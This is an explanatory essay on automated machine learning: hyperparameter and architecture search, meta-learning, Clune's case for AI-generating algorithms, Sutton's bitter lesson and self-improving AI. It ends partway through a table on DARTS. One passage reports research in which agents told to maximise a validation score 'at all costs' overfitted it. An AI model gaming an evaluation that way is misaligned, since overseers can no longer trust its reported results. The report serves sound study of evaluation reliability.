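# Using machine learning to design machine learning, and the case that AI could build itself

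## What people design in a learning system, and what a search can design instead

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, uses search programs to make design decisions that engineers otherwise make by hand when they build a learning system. To tell cats from dogs, for example, an engineer writes a program that adjusts its own numbers until it sorts example photos correctly, instead of writing the rules by hand. Somebody still has to decide what shape that program has, how it adjusts and which photos it gets, and AutoML gives some of those decisions to a second program. In the 2010s, such searches mostly chose numerical settings and network structures. By 2026, language models were rewriting training code. The same line of work underlies the much larger claim that AI systems could take over their own development. It also underlies the idea of recursive self-improvement, where a system's improvements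 to itself also make it better at producing the next ones.

### One small classifier

*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) introduces the subject with a program that takes in a photo and outputs 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. Suppose the program is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic whose result depends on numbers called weights. A small network has perhaps a hundred thousand of them. The weights start out random, and training, not a person, sets their values.

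People pick the rest. The architecture is the number of layers, their widths, the operations they use, and how they connect. The loss is a formula that turns wrong answers into a single number, which training tries to reduce. The update rule is the formula that turns errors into changes to the weights, and the learning rate is a number in that rule that sets the size of each change. People also choose which photos to use, with which labels, and how to divide them. Hoppmann and Scholz put 80% of the photos into a training set, 10% into a validation set for checking progress, and 10% into a test set that the engineer uses once, at the end.

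Engineers call settings such as the learning rate hyperparameters. Klein, Seeger and Archambeau (2021) write in *Hyperparameter Optimization* that there is no general way to choose them, and that practitioners often use trial and error or keep the defaults. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) gives "a very partial list" of hand-designed parts that has dozens of entries, and proposes that algorithms should learn the architectures, the learning rules and the training environments.

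Training itself usually means gradient descent. The program computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. It then moves each weight a little way in the opposite direction, and repeats this thousands of times:

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta \, \nabla L_{train}(w_{t-1})$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights and $\eta$ for the learning rate. Training is slow if $\eta$ is too small, and every step overshoots the low point if it is too large.

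Labelled photos give the classifier a right answer for each example. Often nobody can supply one, and engineers then turn to reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) acts, receives a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more. In Hoppmann and Scholz's racing game, the agent receives the state of the track at each moment and chooses a direction, a speed and whether to brake. It gets a reward of one for reaching the finish and zero otherwise, and a discount factor below one shrinks later rewards, so a fast lap is worth more than a slow one. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. This kind of learner also has hand-made parts, and *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats two of them, the loss and the update rule, as parts that can be replaced by machine-found ones.

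### Two loops, one inside the other

Call ordinary training the inner loop: a fixed learning rule adjusts the weights of one model. The outer loop is a search that changes the design of the inner loop and judges each design by how well the trained model does. Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues (2018), in *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning*, describe this as "nesting two search problems", and one formula covers it:

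$$\min_{d \in D} \; L_{val}(w^*(d)), \qquad \text{where } w^*(d) = \arg\min_w L_{train}(w; d)$$

For each design $d$ in the set $D$, the inner loop finds the weights $w^*(d)$ that minimise that design's training loss. The outer loop measures the loss of those weights on the validation photos and keeps the design with the lowest result. It needs separate photos because a large enough network can memorise its training set and still fail on any new dog. The formula puts few restrictions on $d$. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Dong, 2026), a survey of optimisation problems, classifies hyperparameter tuning, architecture search and the selection of training data under this same two-level form.

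A model with a single weight $w$ is small enough to work through by hand. Let the training loss be $(w-2)^2$ and the validation loss $(w-1.8)^2$. Their minima differ slightly because the training and validation photos differ. Training starts at $w=0$ and runs for five steps. The gradient of the training loss is $2(w-2)$, so each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w-2$ by $1-2\eta$. The outer loop chooses from three learning rates.

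| Learning rate | Multiplier per step | Weight after five steps | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.962 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.98 | 0.032 |
| 1.05 | −1.1 | 5.22 | 11.703 |

The rate 0.3 wins. The lowest rate has not arrived after five steps, and the highest swings further from the target each time.

Taken literally, though, the two-level formula could not have made this choice. The exact minimum of the training loss is at $w=2$ whatever the learning rate, with a validation loss of 0.040, so all three candidates would tie. A learning rate matters only because real training stops after a finite number of steps. Franceschi and colleagues therefore replace $w^*(d)$ with the weights after $T$ steps, and step sizes can then join the things that the outer loop adjusts. (The winning run even beats the exact minimum, 0.032 against 0.040, because it stopped a little short of fitting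 the training set perfectly.)

Finding the answer took three full training runs, one per candidate. Searches throughout the field need repeated training because, as Klein and colleagues note, every iteration of the outer problem means training and validating a model. The computation adds up quickly. Autoresearch, a test bed that recurs in the 2026 literature, is a script by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a small language model while an AI agent edits the training code. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) extracted 14 adjustable settings from it, four of them learning rates, and allowed five minutes of training per candidate. They had 24 hours, but trying every combination of just three values per setting would mean $3^{14}$ candidates, about 4.8 million, and take some 45 years on one graphics processor.

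Meta-learning, or learning how to learn, uses the same two loops but with many tasks instead of one. The outer loop averages the validation loss over tasks such as telling cats from dogs or cats from horses, and searches for a design that can learn a new pair of animals from a few photos. The goal is the design itself, whereas in hyperparameter tuning the engineer wants the trained weights and the design is only a means of getting them.

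### Search space, search strategy, scoring

*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) sorts methods for finding network structures by three components, and any automated design method has the same three.

The search space is the set of designs that the search can express. In the example above, it held three learning rates. A learning rate of about 0.18 would have landed on 1.8 and brought the validation loss to zero, but it was not on the list, so no search of that list could have found it. People nearly always define the space. Elsken and colleagues write that using prior knowledge about what tends to work makes the space smaller and the search easier, but also introduces a human bias that may exclude designs nobody has thought of.

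The search strategy decides which candidate to try next. A program can go through a list, draw at random, or mutate the best designs so far, as evolutionary methods do. It can fit a statistical model to past scores and pick a candidate that the model predicts will score well. It can also use reinforcement learning, where proposing a design is the action and the design's score is the reward. The strategy matters even when the search space stays the same. In the comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, all methods began from a validation score of about 0.991 bits per byte (a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better). Random search reached 0.9873, while TPE, a standard method that models which settings have scored well, reached 0.9768. Much of the gap arose because 56% of the random candidates ran out of memory, against 11% of TPE's. Strategies also differ enormously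 in how many candidates they need. Goldie and colleagues cite 30,000 evaluations for a single run of one evolutionary search over update rules, whereas searches that ask a language model for proposals typically evaluate tens of candidates.

Scoring, which the literature calls performance estimation, gives each candidate a number. Training every candidate in full is the most reliable method, but it often takes too much computation. Elsken and colleagues report that a 2017 architecture search by Zoph and Le occupied 800 graphics processors for three to four weeks. Researchers therefore train briefly, use a smaller model, or extrapolate from the early part of the learning curve, an example given in a later survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023). Each shortcut assumes that the designs that score best under it would also score best after full training, but a five-minute run can favour a design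 that learns fast and then stops improving.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

A validation score is a noisy measurement of a design's true accuracy. With 3,600 validation photos and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 3600}$, or half a percentage point. If a search tries 100 designs that all have a true accuracy of exactly 90%, none is better than the others, but some will score 89.4% and some 90.6% by luck, and the search keeps the highest. The formula in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives an average distance of about 5.015 standard errors between the lowest and highest of 100 draws from a bell curve, so the highest lies about 2.51 above the middle. The winner should therefore score $90 + 2.51 \times 0.5$, or about 91.3%. With four designs the figure would be 90.5%, and with sixteen 90.9%, so the more designs a search tries,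 the more the winning score overstates the true accuracy.

That arithmetic assumes independent errors. Designs tested on the same validation photos share some of their luck, which moves all the scores together without helping any one design win. If half the variance is common to all 100 designs, the winner's expected score drops to about 90.9%.

Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse, and its size depends heavily on the amount of validation data. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better. The final score overstated accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 points with 16 validation items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The distortion is much smaller on ordinary prediction tasks. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) compares the best test score among a search's candidates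 with the test score of the candidate that validation would have picked. Across 58 datasets, the gap averaged 0.11 points after two candidates and 0.27 after 80, though few of the searches ran that long. Even retraining one unchanged design from different random starting points and reporting the best run produces a spurious gain. According to measurements in *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), that gain nearly disappears once a dataset has 5,000 examples.

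There is a good argument that the worry is overdone for honest searches with a decent amount of data. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let AI agents search for good models on eight datasets, with validation sets of at least 5,000 examples. They then compressed each winning strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (word fragments) and gave it to a fresh agent that had no access to the validation data. The fresh agents largely matched the original performance. A prompt that short can hold little information about the quirks of one validation set, so the gains were mostly real. But when the researchers gave agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

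The usual protection is a test set that isn't used to choose anything. A search can also include checks as it runs. *AutoScientists* (2026), a system of cooperating research agents, counts an improvement smaller than twice the normal run-to-run variation only if a second run with a different random start confirms it.

### Is tuning a learning rate already "AI designing AI"?

Under the two-level formula, the worked example counts as using machine learning to design machine learning, because a program chose the design $d$, a single number, by the performance of the resulting model. But the program is a loop of a few lines that tries three values, and a person supplied those values, the network, the loss and the update rule. By that standard, a great deal of routine engineering also counts, so the phrase is not very informative. It is more useful to ask how much of the design the search could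 have changed.

| Open to the search | Still fixed by people |
|---|---|
| One learning rate | The list of values and everything else |
| Fourteen settings of a training script | The range of each setting and the code around them |
| The structure of the network | The menu of layers and connections, the update rule, the data |
| The update rule or the loss | The ingredients of the rule, the tasks that score it |
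| The whole training script | The score, the data, the time allowed per run |
| The tasks and data as well | The outer loop and its final measure |

Autoresearch belongs in the row for whole training scripts. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that Karpathy's autoresearch agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that, when applied to a somewhat larger model, cut its training time by 11%. Critics said he had rediscovered AutoML. Karpathy replied that older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments.

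He is plainly right about the search space, but it is less clear that the extra room helped on this task. When Ferreira and colleagues confined a mid-sized language model to the 14 settings, it reached only 0.9904; when free to edit the code, the same model reached 0.9814. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the frontier models they tried, reached 0.9770 by editing code. TPE, which uses no knowledge of machine learning and could adjust only the 14 settings, reached 0.9768. Ferreira and colleagues count that as a win for the classical method, but with three runs each and a spread of about 0.002 between runs, a difference of 0.0002 is a tie. Their best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which Opus 4.6 adjusted some of a classical optimiser's proposals for the 14 settings.

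An agent may also use little of the freedom it has. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) starts by questioning whether language-model agents search over architectures or merely adjust numbers within one. If an agent is allowed to rewrite everything but only changes four learning rates, its work belongs in the table's second row. The model it tunes need not be its own, either. Kahn points out that Karpathy's agent worked on a different and much smaller model, so none of the 20 improvements made the agent better at finding more.

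## The argument from history: learned parts have replaced hand-designed ones

Karpathy's agent could rewrite a whole training script, but people still chose its data and its score. In 2019, Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, proposed leaving far less to people. His AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would learn nearly all of the design itself and produce general AI, by which he roughly means AI at least as smart as humans. Nobody has built an AI-GA, and his case that it could work rests mostly on the history of machine learning.

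### Clune's argument in four steps

The last step is the conclusion.

1. Researchers have repeatedly begun by designing the parts of AI systems by hand, and learned parts have later replaced them and usually worked better.
2. The learned parts won because data and computation grew until learning them became practical.
3. The same growth now favours learned versions of the machinery of learning itself: architectures, hyperparameters and update rules.
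4. So a search could eventually produce everything that general AI needs.

Clune cautiously calls the conclusion a "tantalizing prospect". To support step 3, he could cite architecture searches whose networks had recently set records on two standard image benchmarks, and early work on learned learning rules.

Clune also gives two arguments that don't depend on the trend. The first is that evolution, a very simple algorithm, started with primitive replicators and produced the human mind, so he calls the learn-everything approach "the only approach that we are certain can work". Here evolution is the outer loop, and what an animal learns during its life is the inner loop.

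The second is the difficulty of the alternative, which he calls the manual path. Researchers first have to find the building blocks of intelligence, such as attention, memory or good ways to explore, and then combine them. A version of one block may work well with some blocks and fail with others, and a machine made of dozens of black boxes is very hard to debug. The most ambitious combinations Clune knew of joined around six to thirteen blocks. Thirteen blocks form 78 pairs that might interfere with each other, and a hundred form 4,950. He also doubted that small teams publishing a few papers a year could do work that might need something like an Apollo programme.

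An automated search would face the same 4,950 pairs, but it can score a whole design without anyone understanding why the parts work together. Each score requires a training run, so the second support shifts the limit from human understanding to computation.

Clune divides the research into three pillars: learning architectures, learning the learning algorithms, and generating effective training environments. He thinks the third is the hardest, and in 2019 it was also the least studied, although his own group had begun work on it. Environments matter because a fixed one limits what any program can learn. Self-play, where a program trains against copies of itself, produced superb Go players, but playing Go won't teach a program to drive or write poetry. Clune expects that people would still supply some starting materials, perhaps including the types of artificial neuron, but he bets that they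 would need to find fewer pieces than on the manual path.

Clune thought it more likely than not that an AI-GA would arrive first, but with "high uncertainty". He expected the manual path to produce better systems in the near to middle term because it uses computation more efficiently, and said a sudden abundance of computation would make him much more confident in AI-GAs. He also argued that even a 1% to 5% chance of AI-GAs coming first would justify a corresponding share of research money.

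### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a similar conclusion from seventy years of AI research. In his account, researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first, but progress levels off and the breakthrough eventually comes from a rival method that uses far more computation. He argues that this happens because a research project lasts a few years, while the falling price of computation changes which method is best over a slightly longer period.

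Clune cites Sutton in support, but their claims differ. For Sutton, the winning method can be search or learning, as long as it makes good use of computation, while for Clune it is always learned. Sutton also wants people to build in only "the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity" of the world. People would still design those methods, and in principle one good hand-written learning algorithm, run on enough hardware, would satisfy him. Clune would have a search find the learning algorithm too, so evidence for Sutton's lesson doesn't necessarily support Clune's third step.

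### Vision, the clearest case

Early researchers tried to program vision directly, and it worked badly. They then settled on a hybrid in which people wrote formulas that turned a photo into a list of informative numbers, called features, and a learning algorithm determined how to weigh them. Clune and others usually mention two features, HOG and SIFT.

HOG, short for histogram of oriented gradients, records which way the edges run in each small patch of an image. Suppose a pixel's right-hand neighbour has brightness 120 and its left-hand neighbour 80, while the pixel below has 130 and the one above 100. The horizontal difference is 40 and the vertical difference 30, which give an edge strength of $\sqrt{40^2 + 30^2} = 50$ at an angle of about 37 degrees. The program repeats this for all 64 pixels of an eight-by-eight patch and adds each strength to one of nine bins according to its angle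 (the full method splits it between neighbouring bins). The patch is then described by nine numbers, which a further step rescales against nearby patches so that a change in lighting matters less. In its best-known use, finding pedestrians, HOG turned a window of 64 by 128 pixels into 3,780 numbers. People had decided what each number meant, and training only set the numbers' weights.

SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, does something similar around distinctive points such as corners. It measures edge directions relative to the dominant direction at each point, which lets a program match the same corner in two photos even if one is rotated or resized.

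The change came with the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photos into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. An answer counted as an error if the right category was not among the program's five best guesses. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, that learned its features from the pixels and had an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, which relied on hand-designed features including SIFT, had an error rate of 26.2%. Many of the filters in AlexNet's first layer learned to detect edges at various angles, so HOG's designers had been right about what to look for first, but nobody had managed to write down what the later layers should detect.

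This is good evidence for step 1 and decent evidence for step 2. Networks of this kind had existed since the 1980s, but they had lacked the large labelled dataset and fast hardware that made AlexNet's win possible. Human design also contributed to the win. AlexNet used newer ideas, such as a simpler activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output) and randomly switching off neurons during training to reduce memorisation.

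### Speech, translation and games

Sutton begins his account of speech recognition with a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Some entrants built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract into their systems. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of unseen states, each producing sounds with probabilities estimated from recordings. The statistical systems won. Deep learning later replaced much of what people still specified by hand in these systems, and used even more data and computation.

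Translation went through the same stages. Rule-based systems gave way to statistical ones, which counted how often phrases corresponded in pairs of translated texts. In the 2010s, single neural networks trained on whole sentence pairs replaced the statistical systems. Clune lists speech and translation as further examples without comparing the old and new systems, so they show the direction of change better than its size.

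The evidence from games is more mixed. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Sutton treats this as a prime example, but it gives little support to Clune's first step, because learning played only a small part in Deep Blue and people had designed most of the formula that rated its positions. Go supports both Sutton and Clune. Hand-written evaluations of Go positions had never worked well, but by playing against themselves, programs learned a value function, which estimates from a board position how likely a player is to win. They still combined this function with a search procedure that people had designed.

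### What people went on designing

About a week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* that its examples rely on a lot of hidden human work. The celebrated image networks are convolutional, and Brooks points out that people designed convolution to handle objects appearing anywhere in a picture. A convolution slides one small filter across the whole image, so a three-by-three filter needs nine weights. A layer that connected every pixel of a 224-by-224 greyscale image to every position in an output of the same size would need about 2.5 billion. That layer could represent everything the convolution can, but it would have to learn to recognize an ear separately at each position. Brooks thought that making a network learn that objects can appear anywhere would increase the computation required "by many orders of magnitude".

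The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, fits Clune's argument even less well. People designed it, rather than finding it through automated search. It appeared in 2017 and displaced recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. Clune notes that a recurrent network can in principle encode any learning algorithm, but the transformer's more specific design, in which every word can draw directly on other words, beat it, partly because transformers train efficiently on parallel hardware.

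Sutton's remarks on vision offer a reply. He says modern networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance, and "perform much better" than systems built on edges or SIFT. People still design parts of these networks, but they design less, and what they design is more general. The same convolution works for images of cats and of tumours. This reply is enough to save Sutton's lesson and a modest form of step 1. It doesn't support step 3, which requires a search, rather than another researcher, to find the next component like convolution.

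### Did they pick the winners afterwards?

By 2019, learned methods were well known to have beaten hand-designed ones in vision, speech and Go. A history made up of those successes will show a clear trend even if many other hand-designed parts were never replaced, and neither essay counts the cases where learning failed.

The encyclopaedia article *Bitter lesson* describes a study of twenty years of papers from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, which found "a strong adherence" to Sutton's principles. This answers the objection that the argument relies on a few famous examples, though vision is the field where the pattern was already clearest. The article also cites *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, which compared reinforcement learning methods and found that general techniques for stabilising training did much better than techniques devised especially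 for reinforcement learning. This result supports Sutton's argument but doesn't directly support Clune's, because people devised the general techniques too.

A fairer way to test Clune's argument is to use a list written in advance, such as his own list of building blocks. It includes attention, skip connections (shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer), layer normalisation (which keeps signals in a steady range) and optimisers such as Adam. In 2019 he suggested that automated methods could learn all of these or find better alternatives. The transformer uses the first three in forms that people worked out, and engineers usually train it with Adam or another hand-written optimiser. On this evidence, step 3 has come true slowly, if at all. Clune could fairly answer that seven years is a short time, since by Sutton's account computer Go lagged behind chess by twenty years.

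### The work moves somewhere else

More broadly, Brooks complains that learning shifts human effort from writing features to choosing network architectures, designing training procedures, and collecting and labelling enormous datasets. He gives the example of a vision network that misclassified a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, and they see red as red under very different lighting. Engineers could build that ability in, or they could collect and label enough photos for a network to learn it. Brooks regards the second as "just as much building knowledge in" as the first. He wants to judge methods by all the resources they use, including people, energy and hardware.

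He is right that the work has moved, but the amount of work need not stay the same. An edge feature written for pedestrians helps to find pedestrians, whereas a network design or a labelled dataset can serve thousands of later projects. The effort per task can therefore fall even while the total rises.

Clune has a different answer, which is to automate the design of tasks as well. He accepts that meta-learning shifts the burden from designing learning algorithms to designing the tasks they learn from, so he makes generating those tasks his third pillar. Someone must still decide what makes a generated environment a good one, and Clune says he doesn't have the answer. His most promising idea is to reward environments that are neither too easy nor too hard, and in which agents from earlier environments learn faster than beginners do.

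The step from the historical cases to general AI also looks weakest here. The outer loop can check its results against labels in vision, transcripts in speech, and wins and losses in Go, but general intelligence has no comparable score. Clune borrows an example from the researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman to show why this matters. You could not breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests, because every bacterium would score zero. He therefore prefers open-ended search, which keeps producing new challenges and solutions without aiming at intelligence, in the hope that intelligence emerges along the way. The record of learned parts beating hand-designed ones on tasks with clear scores is little evidence of whether that would work.

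Brooks also complained that learning systems need vast numbers of examples where a person needs a handful. Clune has a good reply, which is that an extremely wasteful outer loop can still produce an inner learner that needs very little data. Evolution, for example, took an immense number of lives to produce children who learn a word after hearing it a few times.

### Evolution had a planet

The difficulty with evolution as a model is the amount of computation it required, which Clune describes as "unfathomable". Evolution had a planet and about 3.5 billion years, so as an existence proof it shows only that the process can succeed with those resources.

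Evolution also had an environment that nobody needed to design. The algorithm may be simple, but it ran in a world with chemistry, weather, predators and prey, where each new species created opportunities for others. Clune includes "the correct conditions" in his description of what worked. Reproducing those conditions in a simulation may be much harder than reproducing variation and selection.

We also can't infer from Earth's history how often a process like evolution would produce intelligence. Anybody who asks must live somewhere evolution did produce it, so we would observe one success on our own planet whether such successes are common or extremely rare.

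Clune responds to the objection about computation by arguing that engineers don't have to copy evolution. He predicts that using only the principles that made it work will reduce the computation needed by orders of magnitude. That is plausible, because evolution wasn't directed at intelligence and most of it led to other things. But the reduction is a forecast, and evolution itself shows only that the process can produce intelligence without it. Clune leaves open whether enough computation will be available before researchers succeed in building AI by hand.

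### What large language models did to the contrast

Clune wrote just before large language models came to dominate the field, and these models fit neither of his paths well. People designed the architecture, the optimiser and the objective, which in the first stage of training is to predict the next word (or word fragment) of a text. The model learns translation, summarising, programming and much else from the data. Clune's 2019 list had separate entries for planning, causal reasoning, theory of mind (reasoning about what others think) and language. Language models have acquired at least some ability in all of these without a separate module for each.

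This is another success for step 1, since learned skills replaced many hand-built language pipelines at once. But it counts against the second support, because the manual path needed far fewer separately designed blocks than Clune had feared, and companies were willing to assign large teams to a single model. It is not evidence for step 3, because the learner itself is hand-made.

Clune had partly allowed for this. He wrote that if the manual path ever reduced to a few basic principles from which a system learned everything else, it would look more like an AI-GA and would vindicate the idea. This is too generous to his thesis, because it would count as vindicated whether a search or people found the principles, and that is the whole difference between the two paths.

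Sutton doesn't think language models fulfil his lesson. According to the episode description of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), he thinks they are a dead end. As the host reconstructs his reasoning, they can't learn on the job, however large they become, so a new architecture will be needed.

Clune has made language models part of his plan. In the abstract of a talk, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning via Quality Diversity, Open-Ended and AI-Generating Algorithms*, he called pre-training on unlabelled data a likely essential ingredient of AI-GAs. In later lecture slides, *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, he says that building on "giant human datasets" makes AI-GAs possible without a planet-sized computer. One of his examples is a Minecraft player that first learned by imitating some 70,000 hours of online video. It then learned, through reinforcement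 learning, to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a person about 24,000 actions. Random exploration would almost never find such a long sequence.

Using human data addresses much of the worry about how much computation evolution needed, but it weakens the analogy with evolution. Evolution had no recordings of a more advanced species to imitate. A system that starts from human text and video builds on the results of both biological evolution and human culture, so its success wouldn't show that a simple algorithm can produce intelligence from simple beginnings. Starting from human data might still be the faster way to build general AI, and the slides still call AI-GAs the likely fastest path.

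Clune's idea now has financial backing as well. The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026) names him among the founders of Recursive Superintelligence, a company valued at more than $4 billion. Its launch statement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million to build self-improving AI*, promises AI that "recursively improves itself" through open-ended algorithms. In Der Spiegel's *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, Schlak (2026) reports that Clune puts the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. Clune is well informed, but he is also selling the idea to investors, and the article doesn't give a test for whether his forecasts have come true.

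Schlak also interviewed Zitong Yang, who had recently finished a doctorate on self-improving AI at Stanford and was about to join OpenAI. Yang objects, much as Brooks did in 2019, that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. He adds that the systems do not yet judge their own results well enough, and that without such judgement an open-ended algorithm may stop after its first loop.

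## Searching for neural network architectures

Clune based his claim that a search could find the machinery of learning partly on image networks whose structure a program had found. Architecture search, often called neural architecture search or NAS, is automated search over the structure of a neural network, meaning the operations it contains and the connections between them. If a layer applies 64 filters to a photo, a program that tunes only the layer's width can try 32 or 128, but it can't change the operations or connections. An architecture search can replace the layer with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, or add a connection that skips the layer.

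In practice, choosing a network's structure overlaps with choosing its numerical settings. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) revived the field with a program that mostly picked numbers. For every layer, it chose a filter height and a filter width from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a filter count from four values. But it also made structural decisions about which earlier layers fed into each layer. A 15-layer network has 105 possible connections between layers. Together with the 64 combinations of filter settings for each layer, these allow about $5 \times 10^{58}$ designs.

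### A network that writes descriptions of networks

Zoph and Le's search strategy was itself a small neural network, the controller, which they trained by reinforcement learning.

1. The controller outputs probabilities for one choice, such as the filter height in the first layer, and a value is drawn at random from them. That value becomes an input for the next choice, and so on until the description is complete.
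2. A program builds the described network and trains it for 50 passes over 45,000 photos from CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures in ten categories.
3. It measures the accuracy on 5,000 other photos. The reward $R$ is the best accuracy from the last five passes, cubed.
4. The controller's weights $\theta$ change so that choices followed by a good reward become more likely.

In its simplest form, the last step is

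$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \,(R - b) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log P(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}; \theta)$$

where the $a_t$ are the choices and $b$ is a running average of earlier results. Suppose $b$ is 0.729, the reward for 90% accuracy. A network with 92% earns 0.779, so its choices become more likely, while one with 85% earns 0.614 and its choices become less likely. Cubing stretches the two-point gap at the top to five points. The rule needs only the reward, which matters because accuracy has no gradient with respect to a filter height.

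The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors. Its best design had a test error of 4.47%, which fell to 3.65% after Zoph and Le manually added 40 filters to every layer. The best hand-designed network, DenseNet, had an error of 3.74%, or 3.46% with a technique that the search didn't use. People had also chosen the positions of the two pooling layers and tuned the winning network's training settings. So the program found a good network, but it became competitive with the best only after people widened it.

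### Small cells and an ageing population

Zoph, Le and two colleagues made the next search easier by looking for small modules instead of a whole network. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), the controller designs two modules, called cells, and people stack copies of them to build a network called NASNet. One cell keeps its input the same size and the other shrinks it. Cells found using small CIFAR-10 pictures can then be reused in a bigger network for ImageNet.

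In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) kept NASNet's search space but replaced the controller with evolution. A cell in this space starts with two inputs. It then performs five steps, each of which takes two of the results available so far, applies one of eight operations to each, and adds the outputs. There are about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ ways to write down such a cell, though many are equivalent.

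The evolutionary search begins with a population of 100 random designs, each trained briefly. In every cycle, the program picks 25 members at random and copies the most accurate. It usually makes one small change to the copy, either swapping an operation or reconnecting an input, then trains the new network and adds it to the population. It also removes the oldest member, regardless of accuracy. The search stops after 20,000 networks and returns the most accurate one it trained.

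Removing even the best designs when they get old limits the influence of those that only got lucky in training. If the program removed the worst design instead, a lucky one could go on producing copies for the whole search. With ageing, the program removes it after 100 cycles, and its structure survives only if its descendants also train well. Real and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture, and results on an artificial problem where noise was the only difficulty gave it some support.

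Real and colleagues ran their search on 450 graphics processors for about seven days. The winning network, AmoebaNet-A, classified 82.8% of ImageNet photos correctly, against 82.7% for NASNet-A and 81.5% for the best hand-designed network in their comparison. The three networks were roughly similar in size. The researchers then enlarged AmoebaNet-A by hand to 469 million weights and set a record of 83.9%. Nearly half of its final lead over the hand-designed network therefore came from making it larger.

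### From thousands of GPU-days to a few

A GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day. The AmoebaNet search used about 3,150, or just under four hours for each of its 20,000 networks, and discarded almost all the weights it had trained. Weight sharing avoids much of this waste. The program trains one large network that contains every candidate operation and connection. Each candidate is a part of that network and uses its weights, so the program can score it by running validation photos through it, with no separate training. As *Neural Architecture Search* explains, ENAS, a 2018 method by Pham and colleagues, combined a controller like Zoph and Le's with weight sharing. The ENAS search took half a GPU-day.

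Sharing weights saves computation, but the shared weights are a compromise among many designs, so the candidate that performs best with them may not perform best after training on its own.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, short for differentiable architecture search, did away with separate candidates during the search. Each connection runs all of its possible operations at once and passes on a weighted average:

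$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\alpha_{o'}}} \; o(x)$$

Every operation $o$ has an adjustable number $\alpha_o$, and a softmax turns these numbers into shares that add up to one. For example, a connection might have three operations whose outputs for some input are 4, 1 and −2.

| Operation | α | Share | Output | Change in the average per unit of α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
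| Convolution | 1.10 | 0.50 | 4 | +1.00 |
| Max pooling | 0.69 | 0.33 | 1 | −0.33 |
| Unchanged input | 0 | 0.17 | −2 | −0.67 |

The average is $0.5 \times 4 + 0.33 \times 1 - 0.17 \times 2 = 2$. The last column is the share multiplied by the difference between the output and 2. Because the α values have gradients, gradient descent can adjust them to choose between operations. If a higher output would reduce the validation loss, gradient descent raises the convolution's α and lowers the other two.

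The program alternates between the two loops, taking one step on the α values with validation photos and one on the ordinary weights with training photos. At the end it keeps the strongest operations, deletes the rest, and trains the resulting network from scratch. In the example, only the convolution survives and the output jumps from 2 to 4, so the final network differs from the mixture that the search scored, a weakness Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They also show why the two sets of photos must stay separate. When they alternated between fitting the α values and the weights on the combined photos, the resulting design had an error of 4.16%, worse than random search.

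The table gives CIFAR-10 test errors, with and without cutout, a training trick that blanks out a random square of each photo.

| Design | Search cost (GPU-days) | Error without cutout | Error with cutout |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-BC, designed by hand | none | 3.46% | not given |
| Zoph and Le | about 11,000 to 22,000 | 3.65% | not given |
| NASNet-A | 2,000 | 3.41% | 2.65% |
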